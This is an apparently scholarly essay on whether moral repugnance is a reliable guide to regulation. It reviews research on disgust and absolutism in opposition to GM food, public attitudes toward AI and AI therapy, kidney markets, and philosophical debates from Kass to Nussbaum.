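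Hicks (2016), in *No, psychologists haven’t shown that GMO opponents don’t care about evidence*, objected that the main survey never asked people for their reasons. A person might agree with the "no matter" statement because they think consumers have a right to know what they are eating, because the profits go to a few large companies while farmers and shoppers bear the risks, or because industry controls the decisions. None of these reasons depends on the total of benefits and risks, and none requires disgust. Scott and colleagues had considered resentment of companies such as Monsanto but thought it couldn't be the whole story, since people also oppose GM crops that nonprofits develop for poor countries, though this argument doesn't address the right to know.

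### Disgusted or creeped out?

The next critics accepted that an emotion might be involved but thought Scott and colleagues had named the wrong one. In everyday English, "disgusting" can describe vomit, a tax rise or a rude waiter. Someone who calls GM salmon disgusting may mean that it makes them feel sick or only that they dislike the idea.

Royzman, Cusimano and Leeman (2017), in *What lies beneath?*, tried to separate these meanings. They gave 130 students at the University of Pennsylvania seven unpleasant situations, including stepping in dog mess, finding mould on leftovers and shaking a sweaty hand. The students rated how disgusting each was in one session and, three weeks before or after, rated more specific reactions, such as nausea, gagging, disapproval and feeling "creeped out". Three weeks after the second session, in what looked like an unrelated survey, they said how far they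 agreed with prohibiting GM food no matter what its benefits. Scott and colleagues had asked about disgust and GM food in a single session. Spacing the questions out made it harder for students to guess the study's purpose and adjust their answers.

Students who found the seven situations more "disgusting" were more opposed to GM food, with a correlation of 0.25, which replicated the earlier result. But opposition had almost no relation to the tendency to feel nausea, gag or lose one's appetite (0.03), while it was correlated with the tendency to feel creeped out (0.25). Most of the students Royzman and colleagues asked about the term "creeped out" understood it as unease about a possible threat, as McAndrew and Koehnke did.

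The students' views on GM food, nuclear power and stem cell research were also closely correlated. Nuclear power and stem cell research aren't foods, so general unease about strange technology explains this pattern more easily than disgust at food does.

Creepiness was a better predictor than nausea, but no better than the word "disgusting". The sample was also small, so given the margin of error, the true correlation for creepiness could be anywhere from 0.08 to 0.40.

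Inbar and Scott replied in 2018 that the new measure defined disgust too narrowly. In their view, disgust protects people from infection in general, and infection can come through the skin as well as the mouth. Only one of the seven situations, the mouldy leftovers, involved eating. People naturally keep away from a stranger's open sore, and those who do so without gagging may still be disgusted. Inbar and Scott also doubted that "creeped out" meant fear when the subject was sores and cockroaches.

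They also had new data from a survey of 1,559 people in the United States, France and Germany. Respondents imagined someone eating a GM apple and someone eating GM salmon, and for each chose the face closest to the one they would make. For the apple, 23% chose a disgusted face and 19% a frightened one. For the salmon, the figures were 31% and 20%. Disgust was more common than fear for both foods, but more than half of respondents chose an angry or neutral face for the apple, and nearly half did for the salmon.

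Cusimano, Royzman and colleagues (2018), in *Measurement is the core disgust problem*, answered that psychologists since Darwin had treated disgust as a way of rejecting food. They could quote Rozin, who co-wrote the original survey and had defined disgust as revulsion at the prospect of taking something offensive into the mouth. They also said they had claimed that people who are easily unsettled by possible threats are more likely to oppose GM food, not that fear was people's main reaction to it.

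They then showed how much the answer options could change the result. They asked about a thousand people online what they felt when thinking about genetically engineering plants and animals for food. One group had to choose between "angry" and "disgusted", as in part of the 2013 survey. A second had twelve options, including "worried", "suspicious", "neutral" and "grossed out", which ordinary speakers use more strictly than "disgusted". A third wrote whatever was going through their minds.

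| How people answered | Disgust, everyone | Disgust, absolutists |
|---|---|---|
| Two options | 62.2% | 73.3% |
| Twelve options | 2.8% | 6.7% |
| Free writing | 1.7% | 4.3% |

Cusimano and colleagues concluded that the true prevalence of disgust is "about zero". Their experiment does show that most of the disgust recorded with the two-option question was a result of its format, because people who were worried or felt little had to pick one of two words that didn't fit.

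Zero is probably too low an estimate of disgust, however. Only 14% of the people who wrote freely mentioned any emotion, and only 6% mentioned worry, which the researchers consider important. People asked for their thoughts on farming technology don't usually describe their feelings, but they may still have them. The two teams also asked about different things. Imagining someone eating a GM salmon may well be more revolting than thinking about genetic engineering in general, as Inbar and Scott had suggested. Governments should consider the first reaction when predicting how shoppers will behave, and give more weight to the second when predicting how citizens will vote.

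Researchers at an American university measured sweat so that their results wouldn't depend on what people mean by "disgusting". They attached sensors to the fingers of 73 people and showed them pictures, some neutral and some revolting, such as a toilet full of vomit. People whose skin reacted more strongly to the revolting pictures saw more risk in GM food, but not in vaccines, stem cells, pesticides or livestock hormones. This is some evidence that disgust is involved, but other emotions also make people sweat. The participants had also seen threatening pictures, such as a pointed gun, and the analysis did not check whether reactions to those also predicted seeing more risk in GM food.

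Overall, the evidence that GM food makes its opponents feel sick is weak. The evidence is better that they feel a vaguer aversion, which overlaps with unease and perceived danger. People will call this aversion disgust if a researcher offers them the word.

### The same answer in three countries

The critics dispute the role of emotion, but they keep finding, as the original survey did, that most opponents of GM food say they would ban it whatever the benefits. In the 2018 experiment by Cusimano and colleagues, 74% of opponents agreed with the "no matter" statement.

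*Moral Opposition to Genetically Engineered Food* (Inbar, Scott and Rozin, 2025) reports nationally representative surveys of 1,599 people in France, Germany and the United States. In every country, the great majority of opponents objected regardless of the consequences. Slides from an earlier talk on this research, *In Europe and the United States, Most GE Food Opposition is Moral* (Inbar, Scott and Rozin, 2019), give such opponents as a share of all respondents.

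| Country | Absolutists among opponents | Absolutists among everyone |
|---|---|---|
| France | 93.1% | 85% |
| Germany | 87.4% | 73% |
| United States | 81.3% | 53% |

France and Germany therefore had more opponents than the United States, and a larger share of those opponents ruled out any compromise. In all three countries the absolutists were also more likely than other opponents to show the other two marks of a protected value. They said the issue mattered more to them personally, and they were less willing to eat GM food and more willing to take part in activism against it. People who had ticked a box without much thought would be unlikely to answer so consistently.

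Hicks had complained that researchers looked for absolutism only among opponents, as though supporters must be reasonable. Jauernig, Uhl and Waldhof (2023), in *Genetically Engineered Foods and Moral Absolutism*, surveyed both sides in a representative German study. In Germany at least, opponents were significantly more absolutist than supporters and less likely to judge GM food by its results. They were also more willing to donate money to oppose GM food than supporters were to promote it.

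This evidence supports the claim that people sincerely say they refuse trade-offs, but it is much less certain that they would keep to that view. *Is Opposition to Genetically Modified Food "Morally Absolutist"?* reports five studies of people who had agreed with the "no matter" statement. Most of them had misunderstood it, could not give a valid answer, or both. When the researchers clarified the question and screened out people who could not answer it validly, absolutism fell almost to zero. When they helped opponents imagine a world in which GM food was safe and useful, most were willing to welcome it there.

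This is the most serious challenge to the original survey, because it casts doubt on the answers as well as the emotion behind them. Like the sceptical resident asked about AI therapy, many respondents may have answered about GM food as they believe it to be. Inbar and colleagues' evidence of consistency can't rule this out, since someone sure that a food is poisonous would also refuse to eat it and campaign against it.

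The near-zero figure may be too low as well, because it depends on whom the researchers screened out. Some people may be unable to imagine harmless GM food because they are so sure that it is wrong, just as most people can't imagine a beneficial form of child prostitution. Screening them out would exclude some of the firmest absolutists. Agreeing that GM food would be welcome in an imaginary world is also easier than welcoming it in a shop. But in one experiment from the three-country research, some absolutists gave up their position after reading an argument against it. The real share of people whom nothing would persuade is probably well below the 85% of French respondents who said nothing would change their minds.

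### What a food regulator could do about it

Suppose a government must decide whether to allow the sale of a new GM wheat, and half the population says it should be banned no matter what. How the government should respond depends on which explanation of their opposition is correct.

If people are uneasy because they don't know what the wheat might do, the government can reduce the uncertainty by paying for independent trials, publishing the results, and monitoring for years the health of people who eat the wheat. Royzman and colleagues suggested explaining how scientists make GM food, in the hope that a less mysterious process would be less creepy. A regulator who withheld approval until the trials finished would also be giving these citizens what they want, and could expect opposition to fall when the results came in.

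If people find the wheat revolting, trials may achieve very little. Scott and colleagues compare GM food with recycled water, which some people reject however clean it is. A regulator could still use clear labels and separate supply chains to make the wheat easy to avoid. This would treat people's revulsion as a burden to reduce, without assuming it shows that anything is wrong with the wheat.

More evidence of safety would not satisfy the opponents Hicks describes, but it would be a mistake to conclude from this that they were disgusted. A shopper who objects to eating GM food unknowingly needs a label, even if the trials are perfect and nobody feels sick. A farmer who thinks a few companies will take all the profit would care about who owns the seed.

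Trying reassurance first would help show which explanation is right, but the result could still mislead. If disgust produces the belief that the wheat is dangerous, people may distrust every trial and move on to a new danger each time researchers rule one out, sounding worried about risk throughout. But people also distrust trials for good reasons, such as when the seed company paid for them.

The regulator deciding about AI therapy has the same problem, though probably with less physical disgust involved. Before assuming that every resident who would ban AI therapy opposes it on principle, the regulator should check whether they believe the trial results.

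## How long does repugnance last, and what changes it?

A regulator who hopes that safety trials will calm opponents of GM wheat assumes that those opponents can change their minds. Whether people can do so also matters for AI therapy. A permanent ban is an excessive response if the residents' repugnance will fade within a year, but waiting for them to accept the technology is a poor plan if it will last for generations. It also matters why people change their minds. Dropping an objection after learning how the system treats its clients is different from dropping it because the company stopped calling its product a machine.

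### How steady are one person's moral views?

Luttrell and Togans (2020) tested whether people keep an attitude longer when they see it as a moral one. In five studies, 1,395 people rated one or more of 19 topics, including GM food, gun control, coffee and Donald Trump, and rated them again between two days and two months later. In the first survey, they also said how far each attitude reflected their moral beliefs.

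Attitudes were more stable when people saw the topic in moral terms. For two people whose first ratings of a topic were ten points apart on a long scale, the second ratings would be about 8.5 points apart on average if both saw it in strongly moral terms, and about 7.3 if neither did. The difference was larger in the study that included GM food, at 8.5 against 6.4, but only 85 students completed both surveys, and those figures also cover their views on recycling, vegetarianism, Trump and Walmart.

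People who moralize an attitude also tend to be surer of it, which might have explained the result. But Luttrell and Togans found that moralization still made a difference after they controlled for certainty and mixed feelings, although the evidence for this was weak in the first study. The difference depended on how much a person saw the particular topic as a moral issue, and wasn't simply due to some people moralizing everything and never changing their minds.

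The effect is modest, however. Attitudes with little moral content were also fairly steady, and for coffee and recycling the effect was reversed. Two months is also short compared with how long a statute stays in force. For AI, some evidence covers a longer period. Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues found that moralization scores predicted whether people would use AI in a task that some of them did 573 days later.

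Judgments about particular acts can be less steady than this suggests. In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) gave 288 people, nearly all of them British, six dilemmas in which causing one person's death would save five others. About a week later, they presented the same dilemmas with the characters' names changed. In the footbridge dilemma, 10% of participants switched sides of the scale, and in another, 20% did.

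Since the acts were the same both times, anyone who switched sides was wrong at least once. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong point out that this need not worry philosophers if people switched because they had thought of a better reason. But *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time*, which compared several types of moral judgment, found that reasons could not easily explain the changes. In persuasion experiments, too, some of the people who change their answer after reading an argument would have changed it anyway.

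### Societies that changed their minds

Over longer periods, whole societies have changed their minds about what is repugnant. The economist Alvin Roth collected examples in *Repugnance as a Constraint on Markets* (2007). In the early nineteenth century, many Americans thought life insurance profane because it put a price on a death, but later in the century it became ordinary. The sociologist Viviana Zelizer, whose history Roth draws on, found that insurers were by then presenting it as a responsible father's duty to his family.

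Repugnance toward some practices has also grown. Slavery was lawful and respectable in much of the world for thousands of years, and many Europeans paid for their passage to America by binding themselves to years of labour. Both practices are now illegal and widely abhorred.

Roth's cases show that repugnance can grow or fade, but not how likely it is to change. He was looking for practices whose standing had changed, so he left out those like cannibalism, which has stayed repugnant in most places for as long as anyone can tell. Someone who predicts that people will get used to AI therapists because they got used to life insurance is ignoring the practices that stayed repugnant.

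In vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which doctors fertilise an egg outside the body, is a closer precedent because it was a new technology. In a 1969 Harris poll, a majority of Americans thought that producing "test-tube babies" was against God's will. Louise Brown, the first child conceived this way, was born in England in July 1978. The next month, Gallup found that 60% of Americans favoured the procedure and 28% opposed it. In 2024, 82% told Gallup that IVF was morally acceptable.

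The questions differed between these polls, so the figures do not form a proper trend, and some of the change may have come before 1978. The birth of a healthy baby was good evidence against some critics' fear that IVF would produce damaged children, but it was not evidence about whether conception in a laboratory offends God. Anyone who gave up that religious objection in August 1978 had either held it less firmly than the earlier poll suggested, or had been moved by something other than an answer to it, such as photographs of happy parents. They had hardly had time to get used to IVF, since there had been only one such birth.

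Acceptance of IVF also did not extend to everything clinics do. In the same 2024 poll, 49% thought it acceptable to destroy surplus embryos, while 43% thought it wrong. A single approval figure for IVF does not show this disagreement.

European opinion on GM food is harder to interpret. Jauernig and colleagues cite two rounds of Eurobarometer, the European Commission's opinion survey. In the first, 61% of respondents felt uneasy about GM food. In the second, in 2019, 27% named genetic engineering in food as a main concern. The two questions are too different to show the significant drop that Jauernig and colleagues describe, since a shopper can be uneasy about GM food and still worry more about pesticides.

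Gaskell and colleagues analysed an earlier series in *Europeans and Biotechnology in 2010* and found support for GM food declining in many member states, with opponents outnumbering supporters by three to one. Inbar and colleagues' French and German surveys, presented in 2019, still found overwhelming opposition in both countries. GM food may have become a less pressing worry for Europeans, but there is little sign that they have accepted it.

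Opposition to GM food has stayed steady in Europe, but Europeans have had few chances to get used to such food because their farmers grow almost no GM crops. Scott and colleagues noted that opposition had also stayed steady in the United States, where people have eaten GM ingredients since the 1990s. This is weak evidence that familiarity doesn't reduce opposition, because for most of that time no law required companies to label GM food, so few shoppers knew when they were eating it and could get used to it.

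In July 2016, Vermont became the first US state where a law requiring labels on genetically engineered food took effect. *Mandatory Labels Can Improve Attitudes toward Genetically Engineered Food* (Jane Kolodinsky and Jayson Lusk, 2018) compares surveys of Vermonters before and after the change with national surveys, and reports that opposition to such food fell by 19% in Vermont relative to the rest of the country. The comparison rules out causes that affected the whole country equally, but not events specific to Vermont. Congress also overrode the law within a month, so it is uncertain whether such labels have a lasting effect.

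Critics of mandatory labels had warned that shoppers would take them as a sign of danger. The result makes more sense if some opponents had mainly wanted the right to know, which Hicks described. Some people judged the practice less harshly after Vermont changed it, so researchers who count this only as persuasion overlook the change in the practice itself.

### Has familiarity made AI more acceptable?

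Chatbots have been widely visible since the end of 2022, so AI should be a better test of the effect of familiarity than unlabelled soya. *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2022) began a series that has put many of the same statements to representative samples of Americans since 2021. One statement supports a global ban on developing sentient AI, meaning AI that can have good and bad experiences. Among people with an opinion, 58% agreed in 2021 and 62% in 2023. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) reports that agreement reached 66% in late 2024. *2025 End of Year Summary* (Pauketat, 2026) mentions another wave in 2025, but the 2024 results are the latest the group has published.

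Each wave had about 1,100 to 1,250 respondents. With samples that size, a four-point rise could be chance, but an eight-point rise over three years probably isn't. Support for a ban therefore did not fall as AI became far more familiar, and it probably rose.

It is less clear whether the series measures repugnance. Respondents are not asked to set benefits and risks aside, and some might support a ban to prevent the creation of AIs that suffer. In the first wave, 75% agreed that sentient AIs would deserve respect, but support for restricting sentient AI was not correlated with concern for its treatment. People who felt more threatened by AI did want more restriction. Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2023) compared the 2021 and 2023 waves and found significant changes in only nine of 93 measures, including a rise in perceived threat. Growing fear could explain much of the trend without any growth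 in the belief that sentient AI is wrong in itself.

AI itself also changed between the surveys. A respondent in 2021 may have pictured a voice assistant or a film robot, while one in 2024 may have pictured a chatbot that could write a condolence letter. IVF, by contrast, was much the same procedure in 1988 as in 1978, so people were getting used to the same thing. Someone who grows more opposed to AI as it becomes more capable may have become comfortable with the old capabilities and be responding to the new ones.

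Not everyone had become familiar with AI, either. In late 2024, 48% of the representative sample reported none of the experiences with robots or AI that the researchers listed, and only 29% had ever talked with one. The researchers gave the same questionnaire to 1,510 users of Prolific, a website that recruits people for studies. In that group, 64% had talked with an AI, and 57% supported the ban, a smaller share than in the representative sample.

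The Prolific users were also more liberal, less religious and better educated, so using AI may not be what made them less willing to ban it. Pauketat and colleagues found that exposure to AI accounted for about 22% of the difference in caution toward such technologies, while direct experiences with AI did not help explain it. In the first wave, too, owning an AI or robotic device did not significantly predict people's views, but reading and watching more about AI often did. So what people hear about AI may matter more than whether they have used it. On the evidence so far, a regulator could not count on people becoming more accepting simply because more of them try chatbots.

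### Arguments that answer the objection

An argument might remove an objection that time alone does not. Scott and colleagues expected many opponents of GM food to disregard arguments about risks and benefits. At a 2019 conference, Inbar and colleagues presented a test of this on absolutists. An argument that answered the moral objection changed the minds of 31% of them, compared with 18% for an argument about naturalness, 15% for one about safety and 9% for one about "playing God".

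Since people sometimes change their answers for no reason, the 15% figure may reflect little real persuasion. The comparison between arguments is more useful, because random changes should affect all of them about equally. It supports the view that these opponents had a moral objection and were not just frightened. Yet if nearly a third of them could give it up after reading one argument, they can't all have been as firm as they said. Someone could also admit that some benefit would be large enough, and so stop being an absolutist, but still be an opponent.

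Reassurance can backfire. *Against the Grain* (American Marketing Association, 2019) summarises three studies in which messages in favour of GM food persuaded mild opponents but sometimes made strong opponents more opposed. Messages about benefits provoked less of this reaction than other messages did. A government that answers every objection with more assurances of safety may therefore harden strong opponents.

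McPhetres, Rutjens and colleagues (2019), in *Modifying attitudes about modified foods*, tried teaching instead. They suspected that earlier campaigns had polarised opinion by telling people what to conclude, so they explained how genetic modification works and left the conclusion open. First they checked whether knowledge was linked to attitudes by giving 677 Americans a 14-question quiz on GM food. The average score was below six. Among people similar in general science knowledge, religiosity and many other characteristics, those who scored one standard deviation higher on the quiz had attitudes 0.22 standard deviations more favourable.

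In a later five-week experiment, people who learned the science of GM food became more favourable to it, more willing to eat it and less inclined to think it risky. The belief that ordinary tomatoes have no genes is false, and someone whose revulsion depends on it has good reason to give up both the belief and the revulsion.

But in the earlier survey, a preference for natural food had a stronger influence than knowledge, with a coefficient of −0.50, more than twice the size of the one for knowledge. A genetics lesson can correct a mistake about what scientists do to a tomato, but it can't show that naturalness is unimportant. McPhetres and colleagues measured attitudes, willingness to eat and perceived risk, so their results don't show whether the lessons would change the mind of someone who wants a ban whatever the benefits.

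### What payment for kidneys shows about absolute objections

Payment for organs shows more clearly how facts affect a moral objection, because researchers have told people exactly what they would gain by dropping it. Almost every country forbids patients to buy kidneys, and many people die waiting for one. In *Sacred Values?* (2015), Julio Elías, Nicola Lacetera and Mario Macis asked 3,417 Americans whether they would support a regulated system of payment. Some first read about the shortage and how payment might relieve it. Of these, 72% were in favour, compared with 52% of the others.

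In a second experiment that year, *Markets and Morals*, the same economists told people about the general advantages of markets, but this had no effect. Respondents apparently wanted to know whether payment would solve a particular problem, which suggests they were weighing the case and not just yielding to an authority.

The later *Paying for Kidneys?* (2019) measured more precisely how many extra transplants people would want in return for accepting payment to donors. The economists described several systems to 2,666 Americans and varied the number of extra transplants each would bring. About 18% of respondents switched to supporting payment if the gain was large enough. Most others supported or opposed it regardless of the number of transplants. Respondents also judged some systems much more harshly than others, and especially disliked patients paying donors directly, which they thought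 unfair to the poor.

These experiments suggest that roughly a fifth of the public will reconsider a moral objection when they learn what is lost by upholding it. That is enough people to turn a narrow majority into a comfortable one, but far too few to end the disagreement. A legislature could address the complaint about fairness, which more statistics about waiting lists would not resolve, by having a public agency pay donors and allocate kidneys by medical need.

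Baron and Leshner asked people who had called a value absolute to think of counterexamples, cases in which the benefit would be great enough to justify the forbidden trade. Many then stopped calling the value absolute. The exercise also made them less prone to the related error of preferring a more harmful failure to act over a less harmful action. Baron and Leshner concluded that many such values are overgeneralisations by people who have not thought about the exceptions.

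People can accept an exception, though, without changing their minds about the ordinary case. Suppose a resident who would ban AI therapy "no matter what" is asked to imagine a sailor on a damaged boat, weeks from rescue, with no human to talk to. The resident may well allow the sailor an AI therapist. Their opposition is then no longer absolute, and they can no longer claim that no argument would move them, but they can still think it shameful for a city full of people to leave its depressed residents to a machine. A regulator would be wrong to stop counting this resident as an opponent because of the exercise.

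This helps explain why the studies seem to disagree about how fixed moral opposition is. Luttrell and Togans measured whether people stay for or against something, and found that moral attitudes were relatively stable. Baron and Leshner measured whether people keep denying that any exception exists, which is a much more extreme claim and easier to change. Someone who would give up the "no matter" statement within minutes can still feel repugnance for years.

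### Changing the words

A framing effect occurs when describing the same choice differently changes people's judgment of it. Marketing researchers writing in Seed World argue that moral opposition to GM food rests on the belief that natural food is inherently good, which leads consumers to discount the benefits of GM food. They suggest that sellers present GM food as man-made so that shoppers stop comparing it with natural food. Sellers could then "circumvent moral debates" and sell more of it.

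If changing the description wins the shopper's approval, that counts against the idea that the original reaction was perceptive. The food is equally natural under both descriptions, and every shopper who knew what "genetically modified" meant already knew that people had made it. The new approval doesn't support the seller's case either, because it depends on the wording just as much as the old disapproval did.

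Surveys on AI give a rough idea of how much wording can change people's answers. In their paper on the 2021 and 2023 AIMS surveys, Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues (2025) report asking about a pause in AI development in two opposite forms. Support for a pause was 69.1% with one form and 65.9% with the other. This small gap suggests that the majority is not produced by the respondents who agree with almost any statement.

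Context made more difference. In 2023 the group ran a second survey, which *Public Opinion on AI Safety* (Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis, 2023) describes as framed around risk and safety, whereas the main survey was framed around morality. Support for a global ban on developing sentient AI was 61.5% in the main survey and 69.5% in the safety survey. People who have just answered questions about human extinction may be more willing to support a ban. But the researchers did not assign people to the two surveys at random and ran most of the second one later, so the framing may not account for all eight points.

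Both gaps are small compared with the majorities they affect. Friis and Riley found a much larger shift when they asked people to imagine a better and cheaper AI, but that shift came from changing the assumed facts, not the framing.

### When a change of mind is evidence

The distinction matters most to a regulator who treats repugnance as a sign that something is wrong. Suppose 20% of residents condemn AI therapy when an interviewer says "machine" and approve of it when the interviewer says "digital counsellor". The therapy is the same, so at most half of these residents' judgments across the two descriptions can be right. Even if every other resident is always right, at most 90% of the public's judgments can be right. In general, if a share *f* of people switch, the share of right judgments is at most 1 − *f*/2.

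If wording caused the whole eight-point gap in the AIMS surveys and nobody switched in the opposite direction, this limit would be 96%. So the framing effects that researchers have found so far for AI are too small to discredit the public's reaction. They also lend it little support, because the formula gives only a maximum, and people who never switch may be consistently wrong.

It can be hard to tell when only the wording has changed. An interviewer who tells residents that an AI therapist never gets tired will get warmer answers than one who tells them that it feels nothing for its clients. Both statements may be true, and both matter, so residents are not being irrational when they react to the one they heard. They could judge better after hearing both, and a regulator should put more trust in what they think then.

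A moral reaction is better evidence when it responds to relevant facts. In 1788 British campaigners against the slave trade published a diagram of a slave ship, the *Brooks*, showing hundreds of people laid out in rows with barely room to turn over. They meant it to horrify readers, and it horrified many of them by showing what the trade was like. People who had tolerated the trade in ignorance were now better informed, so their new repugnance was more trustworthy than their earlier calm.

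The same reasoning applies to repugnance that survives new information. If residents learn how AI therapy works, see the trial results, hear the case for it and still find it wrong, ignorance no longer explains their reaction. A regulator should take it more seriously than the reaction of people who have heard nothing. It could still be stubbornness, like that of some opponents of GM food who react against whatever they read. One test is to vary facts that should matter to them. Residents who object that the machine cannot care about anyone should object less to a program that a human therapist uses between sessions. If they condemn that just as strongly, they have probably not identified what bothers them.

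The persistence of a moral attitude proves very little about whether it is right. In 1958, 4% of Americans told Gallup that they approved of marriage between black and white people, and approval did not pass half until the 1990s. Many of those who disapproved held their prejudice as a steady moral conviction for most of their lives. Luttrell and Togans note that moral attitudes probably last because people experience them as objective truths about the world. People can experience mistaken convictions that way too, so the explanation applies equally to right and wrong attitudes.

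When repugnance fades, that doesn't show the objection was mistaken. People may stop objecting because they have learned that nothing was wrong, or because of habituation, the weakening of a response to something that keeps happening. Free people in slave societies, for example, saw slavery every day and mostly stopped noticing it. If residents no longer mind AI therapy after ten years, they may have found that clients do well and keep their friends, or they may have forgotten what it was like to have a person listen.

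If people are learning about AI therapy, acceptance should spread first among those who find out the most, such as clients and their families, and it should reverse if the news is bad. If people are only getting used to it, the clients' neighbours should accept it about as quickly just from seeing advertisements, and bad news should make little difference. Clients who have come to depend on a service have a motive to think well of it, but they would at least know what they were approving.

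A government's decision also affects which of these things anyone can observe. Where a state bans AI therapy, residents cannot learn from using it or become hardened to it, so their repugnance may last partly because of the ban. If a state allows it, companies will spend money to make it seem normal. Seven American states now have bans, and researchers could compare them with the rest, much as Kolodinsky and Lusk did with Vermont. They would need to start surveying people soon, before opinion in the states without a ban has had time to shift.

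## Does repugnance reveal moral truth?

Residents who still find AI therapy wrong after learning all about it may be mistaken. Their reaction is evidence that the practice is wrong only if something connects the reaction to whatever would make it wrong, much as light connects what people see to what is in front of them. Philosophers have argued since the late 1990s about whether any such connection exists. Most focused on cloning or sex, and most wrote about disgust rather than moral repugnance in general, so not all of their conclusions apply to AI.

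### Wisdom that reason cannot fully state

In February 1997, scientists in Scotland announced that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, from an adult cell. President Clinton gave a national commission ninety days to report on the ethics of cloning people, and Leon Kass testified before it. In *The Wisdom of Repugnance*, first published as a magazine essay in 1997, Kass (1998) admitted that "revulsion is not an argument" and that people now calmly accept some things that once repelled them. But he called repugnance, in crucial cases, "the emotional expression of deep wisdom, beyond reason's power fully to articulate it".

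Kass supported this with examples including incest between father and daughter (even with consent), sex with animals, mutilating a corpse and eating human flesh. He doubted that any argument could match the horror of these acts, but he didn't think that lacking one made anyone's horror suspect. To him, someone who explained the wrong of incest only by the genetic risks of inbreeding would seem to have missed the point.

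The claim that repugnance can reveal moral truth is harder to dismiss than it sounds, because every moral argument eventually rests on a conviction that has no further argument behind it. Someone who thinks that only suffering matters can say little about why suffering is bad, beyond asking doubters to recall their own. If that conviction can stand without further argument, a conviction about how to treat the dead might too.

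Kass says repugnance expresses wisdom in "crucial" cases, so people need a way to tell which cases those are, and his list of examples doesn't supply one. Nearly every reader already condemns everything on it, and it includes murder and rape, which anyone can give reasons against. Kass insisted that people recoil from cloning because they sense a violation of things they rightly hold dear, not because cloning is strange. But a person who recoiled only from the strangeness could easily believe the same about their own reaction. In 1972 Kass had warned that making babies without sex would weaken support for monogamous marriage. Most Americans have since accepted IVF, but Kass does not see this as proof that he was wrong, because he thinks people can get used to things they should have kept resisting.

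Kass also argued that widespread horror is prima facie evidence, which stands until someone answers it, so those who call it mere timidity or superstition must show that it is. In the regulator's case, the company could not win just by pointing out that the residents can't defend their view, and would have to explain why so many people react this way to something harmless. A regulator could adopt this rule without believing in any wisdom beyond reason, if it had grounds to think widespread repugnance is right more often than not.

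Kass also gave reasons for opposing cloning. He argued that a cloned child would be the twin of its own parent, that cloning would turn having children into a kind of manufacture, and that it would give the makers despotic power over the person they made. If these reasons are good, they count against cloning whether or not anyone feels repugnance.

### A reason not yet put into words

The British philosopher Mary Midgley defended a more modest view in *Biotechnology and Monstrosity* (2000). Opponents of genetic engineering often heard that their objection was just "the yuk factor". Midgley replied that a gut sense of something wrong sometimes has a legitimate objection behind it, which people can spell out in time, weigh, and then endorse or dismiss. She thought that feelings contain thoughts, though not always good ones. A horror of cats, for example, may come only from a chance association.

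The history of cruelty is Midgley's best example. In the sixteenth century most Europeans took judicial torture for granted. A few people, including the essayist Montaigne, found it revolting and said so, and the strength of their feeling made others listen. Over the next two centuries their successors worked out why inflicting needless suffering is wrong, and campaigned against it. It would have been too early to demand a complete theory of punishment from Montaigne.

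Midgley also doubted that people can neatly separate acts that are wrong in themselves from acts that have bad results. Some bad results follow predictably from what is wrong with the act. Habitual lying destroys trust because a liar already treats other people's trust as something to use. Someone who says that selling artificial affection is wrong in itself might add that it will make lonely people lonelier. The two objections may be connected, since they may think that a company that earns money from loneliness does not want to cure it. Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues found that people who moralize AI usually give practical reasons. Another explanation for this finding is that some of those reasons are part of the moral objection.

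The difference between Kass and Midgley matters to a regulator. On Kass's view, residents who never manage to explain their repugnance may still be expressing something true. On Midgley's view, the regulator should listen to them patiently, then decide based on what they turn out to have meant. Once everyone can examine their reason, their repugnance adds little to it, just as a tip-off about a stolen car adds little to the evidence once the police have checked the number plate.

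### Wrongs that disgust might fit

Some philosophers defend disgust as a fitting response to certain wrongs, as fear is to danger. Victor Kumar, in *Foul Behavior* (2017), cited research in which people often reported disgust at cheating, dishonesty and exploitation. Kumar argued that the feeling is accurate because these wrongs do pollute and spread. Journal Entries' *Foul Behavior with Victor Kumar* (2021) explains that such acts pollute by eroding the trust that people expect of one another. Once a few students buy their essays, for example, honest students start to feel like fools. Disgust leads people to shun the cheat, watch for imitators and warn others with a facial expression that everyone recognises.

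Alexandra Plakias suggested something similar in *The Good and the Gross* (2013). *Disgust as Heuristic*, by Fischer, reconstructs her proposal as the claim that moral disgust detects behaviour that is both bad and socially contagious. Fischer found this too simple. Hiding tips from the tax office, taking stationery home from work and passing on secrets all spread easily, yet they rarely disgust anyone. A German man who killed and ate a willing victim in 2001 disgusts almost everyone, but few people would copy him even if they felt no disgust. Contagion also seldom explains why a terrible crime is wrong, since a brutal murder would be just as bad if nobody imitated it.

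A feeling can also be a fitting response to a wrong without being evidence of it. Grief fits a death, but people do not find out about deaths by grieving. If students are disgusted at a classmate because they know he cheats, they may be right to feel that way and still learn nothing new from it. The residents' repugnance is useful to a regulator only if it responds to something the trial results left out.

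Fischer proposes that disgust works as a rule of thumb. If something is disgusting, and people like us wouldn't do it, then it is wrong. Like any rule of thumb, this one can be reliable in one area and unreliable in another. Fischer imagines a man, Steve, who is disgusted by gay sex and several other sexual practices, and finds each time that nobody in his community can give a good argument against them. Steve should therefore stop trusting his disgust about sex. But he is also disgusted by dog fighting and factory farms, and each time he finds good reasons to object to them. If he is then disgusted by the way a gentle family farm slaughters its animals, and cannot say why, he may trust the feeling for a while.

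Repugnance toward AI therapy has no track record of its own, so judging its reliability depends on which older kind of repugnance we compare it to. Repugnance at new medical techniques has a record that looks poor, because many people who thought test-tube babies offended God soon changed their minds. Repugnance at businesses that profit from vulnerable people looks much more reliable, since it helped to end the slave trade. AI therapy is a new technique that a business offers to vulnerable people, and Fischer's rule doesn't settle which comparison to use.

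### Whom disgust has hurt

Martha Nussbaum's *Hiding from Humanity* (2004) is the best-known attack on disgust as a guide to law. Nussbaum argued that disgust is a response to contamination, and above all to reminders that humans are animals who leak, decay and die. People cannot escape these facts about themselves, so they project them onto others. They have described Jews, women and gay people as slimy, smelly or diseased, then used the resulting revulsion to subordinate those groups. Fischer quotes Nussbaum's view that disgust is "especially likely to be normatively distorted", and adds that the Nazis used the language of repugnance to justify genocide.

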